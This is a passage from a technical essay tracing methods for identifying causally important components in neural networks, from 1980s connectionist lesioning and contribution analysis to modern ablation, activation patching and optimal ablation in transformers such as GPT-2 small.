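# Identifying causally important components inside neural networks, from 1980s connectionism to mechanistic interpretability

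## The question, the networks and what "causally important" means

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using many simple arithmetic units. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those units by working through examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every number in it, but the printout doesn't explain why the network gives one answer and not another. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky wrote that if you open up either a network or a brain, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". They wanted to know what role each unit plays and which units a network could do without.

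Researchers have worked on that question mostly in two periods. In the 1980s, connectionists, many of them psychologists, built small networks as models of perception, memory and language. Mechanistic interpretability is the present-day effort to reverse engineer much larger networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this effort to a programmer working back from a compiled program to readable source code. Researchers in both periods have looked for the components responsible for what a network does. A component can be any internal part, from a single unit or connection to a whole layer.

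### Units, weights and training

Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, gives the standard description. Each unit has an activity level, or activation, which is just a number. Each connection between two units has a weight. To get the activation of unit j, multiply the activation y of every unit that feeds it by the weight w on the connection, add up the results, and add a bias b, a constant that makes the unit easier or harder to turn on:

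xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ + bⱼ

The total then goes through a nonlinear function. A common choice in the 1980s was the logistic function, yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)), which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Input units take their values from outside the network, output units give the network's answer, and the units in between are called hidden units.

Networks have hidden units because some tasks are impossible without them. The classic example is exclusive-or, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the inputs connect only directly to the output, weights that let each input turn it on alone will also turn it on when both inputs are on. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) show how a single hidden unit solves this. The unit has a threshold of 1.5 and receives a weight of 1 from each input, so it comes on only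 when both inputs are on. Its weight of −2 to the output then cancels the inputs' direct effect. A person chose this unit's weights and knows its purpose.

Training removes that knowledge. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularized a procedure in which the designer supplies only inputs and the desired outputs d. The error is E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is the network's actual output and the sum runs over all output units and examples. The procedure computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect E, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error: Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step. The task constrains the hidden units only by requiring correct outputs. Earlier connectionist models of word perception and verb learning had assumed an internal representation that seemed reasonable. With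 back-propagation, as Hinton puts it, the learning procedure has to decide implicitly what the hidden units should represent. Alan Turing anticipated this in 1950, in a remark quoted in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024), when he wrote that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

At first, researchers could find out what the parts of a network did by inspecting them. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six inputs and two hidden units to detect whether a row of ons and offs was symmetrical. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the weights on mirror-image positions had become equal in size and opposite in sign. The inputs from a symmetrical row therefore cancel out at both hidden units, which stay off, and the output unit comes on only when both are off. Another of their networks learned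 two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship ("Colin", "has aunt"), it had to produce the right relative. It trained on 100 of the 104 facts and got the other four right. Among the six hidden units that received the person's name, one mostly separated English from Italian, another coded the generation, and another coded the branch of the family. The input didn't encode any of these features, since each person just had a separate input unit.

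Weights can be misleading, though. Mozer and Smolensky list several reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights might not be important. Its effects may cancel each other out, or they may fall on units that are already near the limit of their range or have hardly any influence of their own. The unit's activity may also barely vary, in which case a bias would do the same job. Mozer and Smolensky argue for comparing how well the network does with and without the unit, and they define the unit's relevance as the difference in error.

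### Transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each one into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It does no processing itself. Because each layer adds to the stream without replacing it, information can bypass one or more layers and still reach the output.

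The model has two kinds of layer. In a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, hidden units much like those of the 1980s process each token's vector separately. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give every token so far, combines information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, which makes it easy to remove one. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it as the next token.

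### Three different questions

If a hidden unit is active whenever the input contains a plural noun, its activity is correlated with plural nouns. Researchers often look for such correlations by probing, which means training a small separate classifier to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner offer an analogy in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. If block letters were thrown into a pond, someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

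Whether the output depends on a unit is a separate question from what the unit's activity correlates with. A unit may track plurals perfectly without feeding into anything. Mozer and Smolensky's constant unit correlates with nothing, yet removing it might wreck the output, because the units it feeds have weights adjusted to that constant.

Knowing that a network fails without some unit doesn't show whether the unit detects plurals, counts nouns or only supplies a constant. Millière and Buckner set out three conditions a philosopher would want met before saying that a pattern of activity represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. Probing bears only on the first condition. Calling a component "causally important" means that the network's behaviour depends on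 it. A probe can't establish that dependence, and the component's function may still be unknown after other methods have established it.

### Causation as what would change

The idea of dependence at work here has a developed theory behind it. On the interventionist view of causation, X causes Y if setting X to a different value would change Y. The stress falls on *setting*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to explain why. A low reading goes with storms, because low air pressure produces both. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand has learned nothing about the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the second case with a "do" operator:

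P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

In Pearl's framework, every variable has an equation that sets its value from its direct causes. An intervention on X replaces X's equation with a constant and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Outside a computer, it is hard to change one variable without disturbing others. Giving a patient a pill changes both what is in the patient's blood and what the patient expects, so the drug may not be what caused a recovery. The philosopher James Woodward therefore adds conditions for testing whether X causes Y: the intervention must completely control X, must affect Y only through X, must not share a cause with Y that affects Y by another route, and must leave Y's other causes unchanged.

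A neural network easily meets all of these because its equations are the program. A researcher can stop the computation halfway, overwrite one activation, and let the rest run with the same weights, then rerun the same input without the change for comparison. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, name this as the great advantage over studying brains. Philosophers also argue about causes that nothing could manipulate cleanly, such as the moon's pull on the tides, but that worry doesn't apply to a number in a computer's memory. The drawback is that a researcher can just as easily set an activation to a value the network would never produce.

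One more point from this theory matters a great deal. The effect of changing X from x′ to x is the difference between two outcomes, with everything else in some background state B:

effect = Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

When causes simply add up, the effect of changing X doesn't depend on the background B, but otherwise the same change can have a large effect against one background and none against another. A claim that a component is causally important is therefore incomplete without specifying the outcome it matters for, the other value it is compared with, and the state of the rest of the network.

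### Two small networks and one sentence

Two tiny networks illustrate this. Each has two hidden units, h1 and h2, which feed a single output Y and don't affect each other. Each network is run on two inputs, one at a time. On the clean input, which produces the behaviour of interest, h1 = h2 = 1. On the corrupted input, which is the same except for the detail that determines the behaviour, h1 = h2 = 0.

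- Either-unit network: Y = min(1, h1 + h2). One active hidden unit is enough.
- Both-units network: Y = max(0, h1 + h2 − 1). The output needs both.

| h1 | h2 | Y, either-unit | Y, both-units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without intervention, both networks produce only the states in the top and bottom rows, where they are identical and h1 tracks the output perfectly. Observation alone can't distinguish the networks, because the states in the middle rows occur only when someone intervenes.

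Setting h1 to 0 on the clean input leaves the either-unit network's output at 1 but lowers the both-units network's output from 1 to 0. Setting h1 to 1 on the corrupted input raises the either-unit output from 0 to 1 but leaves the both-units output at 0. An experimenter who ran only the first test would call h1 vital in the both-units network and useless in the either-unit network, and one who ran only the second would conclude the opposite.

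Geneticists face a version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gene complex that produces some trait and a second complex that switches on only if the first is disabled, so knocking out the first doesn't change the trait. Holding the second complex inactive while varying the first reveals the first one's effect. Both units in the either-unit network are active all along, unlike the two gene complexes, but the same method works. If h2 is held at 0, h1 completely controls the output.

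The standard example for a real model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that starts "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, drop the one that appears twice and give the one that is left. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

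Testing whether a head matters here requires a single number that measures the behaviour as components are altered. Wang and colleagues mainly use the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as the effect of a head that only signals that some name comes next, so the result reflects only the choice between the two names. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, built from 15 templates, the average logit difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since other words are possible too. For corrupted inputs, Wang and colleagues kept the templates but used three unrelated names, so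 that no name appears twice and the rule cannot be applied.

### Whose ideas are these?

Lesioning units in 1988 and switching off attention heads today look like the same kind of experiment, but people disagree about whether one descends from the other. Sharkey (2025) says that it does in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a response to the common complaint that mechanistic interpretability still lacks agreed concepts and methods. Sharkey holds that the field took nearly all of its concepts and methods from connectionism and computational neuroscience, including the ideas that networks represent things and that one representation can spread over many units. The methods are also similar, since neuroscientists burn, cool or stimulate parts of brains for the same reason that interpretability researchers intervene on activations. Sharkey admits that this framing is subjective, and that someone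 who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could fairly disagree.

Some people who replied accept the likeness but doubt what it proves. A commenter with a background in neuroscience pointed out that the shared ideas date from a time when psychology, neuroscience and AI were hardly separate fields, so it's doubtful that neuroscience deserves the credit for them. The same commenter noted that turning something up or down and seeing what happens is the most basic experiment in any science. Another complained that the story leaves out explainable AI and causal discovery, where researchers had already written about many of the same difficulties. Adam Shai agreed that the framework was inherited but thought it a poor one, because researchers using it still haven't made much progress on artificial networks, even though these are easy to experiment on. Shai also doubted that Sharkey's proposal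 to split up a network's weights instead of its activations departs much from that framework.

Saphra and Wiegreffe tell a different history, about which researchers read each other's work. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers, to distinguish it from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. Around 2021, researchers doing this work began studying language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of networks since about 2016, but the newcomers mostly didn't engage with them. They rediscovered some of the earlier methods and repeated earlier debates, including the one over correlation and causation. One rediscovered method is activation patching, which means running a network on one input while setting a component to the value it had on another. A popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper,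 but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

This history makes a smooth inheritance hard to believe, and so does one of Sharkey's examples. Neuroscientists had described neurons that respond to several unrelated things perhaps as early as 1998, yet the discovery of such neurons in artificial networks caused a crisis in the young field. Sharkey's list shows a strong resemblance, but two groups can resemble each other because they face the same problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the word "mechanistic" to the causal mechanisms of the theory of causation, but observe that current work under the label rarely mentions causality.

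## Removing a component, and what to put in its place

The most direct way to find out whether a network depends on a component is to take the component out and see what happens. Mozer and Smolensky define the relevance of unit i as

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the network's error over the training set. A positive score means that the network does worse without the unit. A score near zero means that the unit makes no difference, and a negative one that the network does better without it. For a behaviour measure where higher is better, such as the logit difference, the sign flips, and researchers report how far the measure drops.

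An input can have a sizeable weight even though removing it hardly changes the network's error. Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network with four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the right answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The network could have got everything right using A alone, but training also gave B and C sizeable weights (1.23 and 0.83, against 3.15 for A) because they were partly correlated with the answer. Averaged over 100 trained networks, removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others hardly changed it.

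The drawback is the amount of computation. Each score requires a fresh pass through the data with one unit removed, so n units and p examples take n × p runs. For transformers, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that a model with L layers of H attention heads needs L × H separate evaluations. The language model BERT needs 144. Michel and colleagues ran them in 2019 and found that most heads contributed little. This approach is practical for heads, but much less so for the individual connections of a large model.

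In the two example networks, the output on the clean input should be 1, so the error is 1 − Y. Setting one hidden unit to 0 gives these scores:

| | Remove h1 | Remove h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Either-unit network | 0 | 0 |
| Both-units network | 1 | 1 |

Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that one unit, but the scores aren't shares of the credit. They add up to 0 in the either-unit network, although the two units produce the entire output, and to 2 in the both-units network, although the output can fall by only 1.

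### Lesions, noise and relearning

Many connectionists removed parts of networks to imitate brain damage, and deleting one unit at a time was only one way to do this. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes Small's 1991 classification of lesions. A focal lesion removes a group of neighbouring connections or hidden units, which is a reasonable model of a stroke. A diffuse lesion changes every weight a little, either by multiplying them all by the same factor or by adding random noise, which suits models of illnesses such as Alzheimer's disease.

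Only a focal lesion can show that a particular component matters. A diffuse lesion measures how much damage the whole network can withstand, but it can also expose a dependence that single removals miss. If both connections to the output in the example networks shrink to half strength, the either-unit network still gives 1 on the clean input, while the both-units network drops to 0. At a quarter of full strength, the either-unit output also falls, to 0.5, even though removing either unit alone did not change it.

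The best-known network of this kind is NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained to convert written English into speech. Its memory of how to pronounce words was spread across many units. When they damaged the connections, performance fell slowly, and no single unit or connection was essential. The damaged network also relearned much faster than it had originally learned. Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) had seen fast relearning in a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. Their network linked written words to meanings, and after damage, retraining it on some of the words partly restored others left out of the retraining.

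These results make a near-zero removal score harder to interpret. If the same weights store many words, each weight can contribute to all of them without being essential to any. Fast relearning also suggests that the damage left much of the original knowledge in place, even where the outputs were wrong.

Retraining after a removal also changes what the experiment tests. Mozer and Smolensky retrained their networks after each cut because they wanted smaller networks that still worked. Retraining shows whether a network can learn to do without the unit. Testing whether the network currently depends on the unit requires keeping the other weights fixed. The difference also matters to psychologists because patients relearn too. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Plaut, 1992) discusses the implications for rehabilitation, and Bullinaria warns that relearning can alter the pattern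 of deficits that a modeller is trying to explain.

### Every removal is also a replacement

Deleting a unit has the same effect as setting its activity to zero, because the units it fed still add up their inputs and the deleted unit now contributes zero to the sum. Zero may be an unusual value for that unit. Mozer and Smolensky remarked that a bias could stand in for a unit with nearly constant activity, which suggests replacing a unit's activity with its average instead.

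Consider a unit u whose activation is always close to 10, and another unit s that carries the useful signal. The output is Y = max(0, s + u − 10), and there are two inputs:

| Input | s | u | Y, intact | Y with u = 0 | Y with u = 10, its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation changes the output by 2.0 on average, which would suggest that u is vital, while mean ablation changes it by 0.1, which would suggest that u is close to useless. The results differ because something has to supply the 10, but u's small variations from one input to the next hardly matter. Mean ablation is the better test of whether u carries information about the input.

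Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. The later layers learned their weights while the component was adding its usual amount, so there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it "an arbitrary value to the model". Networks trained with dropout are one exception, because dropout switches off random units during training and the rest of the network learns to cope with zeros. Dropout also encourages the network to spread the same work over many units, which makes that work harder to locate.

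Setting weights to zero is also less of a problem than setting activations to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing damaged weights in a small Gemma model with setting them to the average for the whole weight matrix. The two methods gave very similar results because the average weight was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. Activations don't tend to average out near zero, as u shows.

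Mean ablation keeps the component's constant part and removes its variation. If everything downstream were linear, the mean would be the constant replacement that gives the smallest average squared error in the output. But networks aren't linear, and the mean may be a value the component never takes. In the example networks, h1 is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so its mean is 0.5.

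Resampling avoids that by using the component's actual value on some other input, chosen at random. Each value is now one that the component really produces, but it may carry information about the wrong input. Here is the increase in error when h1 receives each replacement, on the clean input and then the corrupted one:

| Replacement for h1 | Either-unit: clean, corrupted | Both-units: clean, corrupted |
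|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Resampled, on average | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

Across the two inputs, zero ablation gives h1 an average score of 0 in one network and 0.5 in the other, while mean ablation and resampling give it 0.25 in both. An experimenter who reported only the average from mean ablation or resampling couldn't tell the networks apart.

Activation patching is a more selective version of resampling that takes the replacement value from a corrupted input differing from the original only in the detail that determines the answer. In their study of the Mary-and-John sentences, Wang and colleagues combined this idea with averaging by replacing activations with their mean over corrupted sentences.

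### The best available constant

Different replacements can give different scores, and Li and Janson look for a principled way to choose among them in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They think a component's importance depends on how well the model could have done without it. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. In deletion, the model loses information about the input that it needed. In what they call spoofing, the replacement supplies misleading information. It may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may produce a combination of signals that later layers can't handle.

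Replacing a component's value can insert false information as well as remove the correct information. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs with different labels, and only component A distinguishes them. Without A's information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, and the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) is ln 2, or about 0.69. Replacing A's value with its value from the other input instead makes the classifier give the wrong label a probability of 1, so the loss is infinite.

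Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. They therefore replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction for input X, M_A(X, a) is its prediction with component A set to a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so the deletion is complete. The loss from the best constant, a*, is also no higher than the loss from resampling, because the resampling loss is an average of the losses from many constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

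Li and Janson tested all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. Since the optimal constant contains no more information about the input than the other replacements do, Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under those methods to spoofing. If they are right, spoofing causes nearly nine tenths of a typical component's loss under zero ablation, and removing the component's information about the sentence causes only the rest.

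The choice of replacement also changes how components rank in importance. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from matched corrupted inputs, which they consider the best of the older methods when suitable inputs exist. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

The choice of replacement has an even larger effect on circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network that is meant to be enough for some behaviour, and researchers test one by ablating everything else. Wang and colleagues had found a circuit for this task by hand. Under the older replacements, automatic searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Much of the hand-built circuit's apparent shortfall therefore came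 from what researchers had put in place of the rest of the network.

Still, the loss after optimal ablation can be low even when the intact network used the component. The best constant for h1 over the two inputs is 0 in the either-unit network and 1 in the both-units network. With those constants, both networks give the right answer on both inputs, so optimal ablation scores h1 as 0 in each. This is the correct answer to Li and Janson's question, because h2 carries the same information. But the constant 1 turns a network that needed two active units into one that copies h2. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms that the model wasn't using. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping spare mechanisms. But that argument doesn't apply to the both-units network, which has two units that always agree and no spare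 mechanism.

Researchers have since adapted the method. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation among its ways of searching for circuits, with up to 1,000 training steps for each constant. It computes all the constants in advance, whereas Li and Janson adjust them during the search, because the best constant for one component depends on what else is missing. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the search by approximating the loss with a quadratic curve, which gives a formula for the best constant:

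c* = (Σ hₛaₛ / Σ hₛ) − (Σ gₛ / Σ hₛ)

For each example s, aₛ is the unit's activation, and gₛ and hₛ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to that activation. The first term is the mean activation, weighted by curvature. The second term shifts that mean in the direction that reduces the loss. If the curvature is the same for every example and the slopes sum to zero, the result is the ordinary mean.

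Another approach is to test many degrees of ablation instead of looking for a single right replacement value. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which breaks a network's weight matrices into smaller parts, calls a part unimportant for an input only if the output stays the same however much of that part is ablated. The output must also stay the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed. This test is stricter than replacing a part with one well-chosen constant. On the clean input of the either-unit network, h1 or h2 could count as unimportant, but not both.

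### How much the choice matters in practice

Sometimes the main finding is the same whichever replacement is used. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tests them on recalling facts. The first MLP layer ranked highest whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value swapped in from another input, though the sizes of the effects differed. Other results depend more on the replacement. On the Mary-and-John task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ranking heads by single ablation scores 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with the mean.

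It makes a great difference whether the experimenter removes a few components or removes everything except a few. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured both on a model with the GPT-2 small architecture:

| Replacement | Remove the circuit: prediction changes | Keep only the circuit: prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

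The left column would support the same conclusion whichever row a researcher used, but the right column would not. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a given position lowers the score of the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes that effect, so the correct token can score higher than in the intact model. Using mean or resampled values instead of zeros leaves much of the effect in place.

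This matters for one of Oskin's main results, that eight components are enough to produce a typical prediction, because that test also zeroes everything else at the position. Eight random components never produced the prediction in 115 attempts, so the choice of components clearly matters. It is much less clear whether the chosen eight would be enough if the other components had normal values instead of zeros.

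### Activations the network would never produce

A more general objection to all these methods is that an intervention can put the network into a state that no real input would cause, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens even when every replacement is a natural value. Suppose a layer has two units whose joint activations always lie within a circle of radius r. One input puts the first unit at its maximum, r away from the centre, and another input does the same for the second unit. Copying the first unit's value into the run on the second input gives a combination that lies r√2 from the centre, outside the circle.

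They found the same thing in practice with three common methods. The first adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. The second rebuilds an activation from features learned by a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses training to find the directions in which a network stores some variable, then swaps values along them. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural activations differ from each other.

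Some of these departures are harmless, because the next layer's weights ignore them. Others are what Grant and colleagues call pernicious. They give an example with four activations feeding three hidden units, where the network answers "class A" if any hidden unit is active. The third hidden unit subtracts the last two activations from the first two:

third unit = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The third unit stays at 0 for every natural input of either class. One class B input has activations (0, 0, 1, 0), and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding them gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the third unit to 0.5 while the other two stay at 0, and the answer changes to class A. An experimenter would think that the added difference had worked through the network's usual mechanism for recognising class A, but it worked entirely through a unit that no natural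 input activates.

A replacement can also look safe in one context and cause problems in another. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal and a third class to this network, the altered activation still led to class A in some contexts, but in others it changed the answer to class C at signal strengths where no natural input would have done so.

Li and Janson had already given one reply to the general worry. Within a layer, the value of almost any neuron can be worked out from the others, so changing one neuron alone nearly always creates an unnatural combination. An experimenter who refused to create such combinations could hardly intervene at all. Li and Janson argue that experimenters should instead avoid spoofing, which can also happen with natural activations.

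The example networks support them on this point. Setting one unit to 0 while the other stays at 1 is off-distribution by any definition, but only a mixed state like this distinguishes the two networks.

Grant and colleagues say that the harm depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that changing some direction controls the output, an unusual route may not matter, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that the network normally uses that direction. As a partial remedy, they add a term to the training of DAS that pulls altered activations towards natural ones with the same values of the variables. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making DAS less accurate. In a small artificial task, they trained DAS either on its usual goal of producing the right output or on a version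 of the new term alone. The distance between altered and natural activations was 0.032 with the usual goal and 0.007 with the new term, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. They warn that smaller departures reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) tries to catch bad interventions by flagging patched activations that lie too far from the normal range. It labels a flagged activation pernicious if it also has a large effect on the output. But an important component should have a large effect too, so this rule can't separate a false mechanism from a real one.

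Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance properly by building hidden pathways into four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways never fired on the test sentences, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then disabled the pathways to see which successful interventions had depended on them. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with the right pronoun.

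Distance from normal activity was a poor warning sign of false success. Liu and Chen scored it by how often it ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes were usually closer to normal activity than the genuine ones. They suggest that a hidden pathway can alter the decision with a small change in activity, while the real mechanism often needs a larger one.

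Testing the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen clamped each later MLP unit to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units had left their usual range. It did much worse, 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

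Liu and Chen then ran the test on the models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, because the test had detected 80–94% of the false successes that involved such units and would probably have detected them here if they were common. But it had detected at most 2.6% of the false successes that involved only abnormal combinations, so this experiment can't show how common those are. They didn't test zero or mean ablation.

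Their results are less reassuring about methods that search for a replacement. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained on a model with planted pathways that pushed units out of range, 81–100% of its successes ran mainly through those pathways. Optimal ablation has less freedom than DAS because its constant can't change from one input to the next. But it also uses gradient descent to search for a value that gives the right output, and that search doesn't favour the route the network normally takes.

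## Contribution: multiplying an activation by its outgoing weight

Contribution analysis calculates how much each unit adds to the output by multiplying the unit's activation by the weight on its connection to the output unit. It takes only one run of the unaltered network, whereas ablation takes a new run for every component and a choice of replacement value. Looking at only the weight or only the activation can be misleading. A unit with a weight of 5 adds only 0.1 if its activation is 0.02, while a unit with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 0.9 adds 0.45. A fully active unit adds almost nothing if its weight is 0.01.

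Sanger introduced the method in 1989, with one more factor:

contribution = weight × activation × sign of the target

The target t is the correct output for that input. If targets are 0 and 1, the last factor is 2t − 1, which is −1 when t = 0 and +1 when t = 1. A positive contribution then pushes the output towards the target, and a negative one pushes it away.

Sanger applied this to a small version of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. This produced a three-dimensional table of contributions, one for each combination of hidden unit, output unit and input. Sanger then analysed slices of the table with principal components analysis (PCA), which summarises many correlated measurements by the few combinations that vary most. According to Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* (1993), a slice for one output unit gave information about how responsibility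 was distributed over the hidden units, and a slice for one hidden unit about that unit's own responsibilities.

### Connections that skip layers

Shultz and Elman wanted to analyse networks built by cascade-correlation, a training method that adds hidden units one at a time. Each new unit gets its own layer and connects to everything after it, and the inputs also connect straight to the output. Studying only the hidden activations would miss whatever travels along those direct connections. Shultz and Elman therefore counted every unit that feeds the output, inputs included:

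cᵢⱼₖ = wⱼₖ aᵢⱼ 2tₖᵢ

Here wⱼₖ is the weight from sending unit j to output unit k, aᵢⱼ is the activation of j on input i, and tₖᵢ is the target. The targets were −0.5 and 0.5, so 2t is again −1 or +1.

One test was a continuous version of exclusive-or. The inputs were 100 points in a square, and the output had to be positive in two diagonally opposite quadrants and negative in the other two. PCA of the contributions grouped the points into four clusters of 25, one per quadrant, although neither of the two components had a clear role of its own.

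In a harder test, the network had to tell which of two interlocking spirals each of 194 points was on. Every point (x, y) has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other spiral. The analysis treated mirror-image points alike, so it didn't show how the network told the spirals apart.

Shultz and Elman suspected that multiplying contributions by the sign of the target was a problem. If two mirror-image points have equal and opposite contributions, multiplying one set by −1 makes them identical. They also pointed out that a network doesn't use the target to compute an answer, only to correct its errors during training. But without the sign, a researcher can't tell which contributions help and which hinder.

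Dropping the sign was not enough. In a follow-up, *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane noted that the earlier analyses had also rescaled every contribution to have the same variance. A connection has the same weight for every input, so this rescaling cancels the size of the weight and leaves only the variation in activation, which defeats the purpose of multiplying the two. When they left out both the sign and the rescaling, two components together separated the spirals for all but 22 of the 194 points. On exclusive-or, one component now separated positive from negative outputs, and two others tracked x and y.

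Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* handles the sign differently, using the sign of the network's own output, so a positive contribution supports whatever answer the network gave. The result matches Sanger's whenever that answer is right, and the method uses no information that the network lacks.

Whichever sign is used, contributions can't distinguish the two example networks. Both hidden units have a weight of 1 to the output, and on the clean input both have an activation of 1:

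| | Contribution of h1 | Contribution of h2 | Bias | Total | Output | Output without h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both-units | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing h1 lowers the total by exactly its contribution in both networks. In the either-unit network, the total falls from 2 to 1, but the output stays at 1 because it is capped there. In the both-units network, the total falls from 1 to 0, and the output falls with it. Dividing each contribution by the total, as Bullinaria does to measure how distributed a network is, would distinguish the two cases, because h1's ratio is 0.5 in the first network and 1 in the second.

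### Information that the network doesn't use

Bullinaria compared contribution-based methods with several that ignore the output weights, using a modified NETtalk with 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task needed. The network learned to pronounce all 2,998 training words, including irregular ones, and got 98.8% of a standard set of made-up words right.

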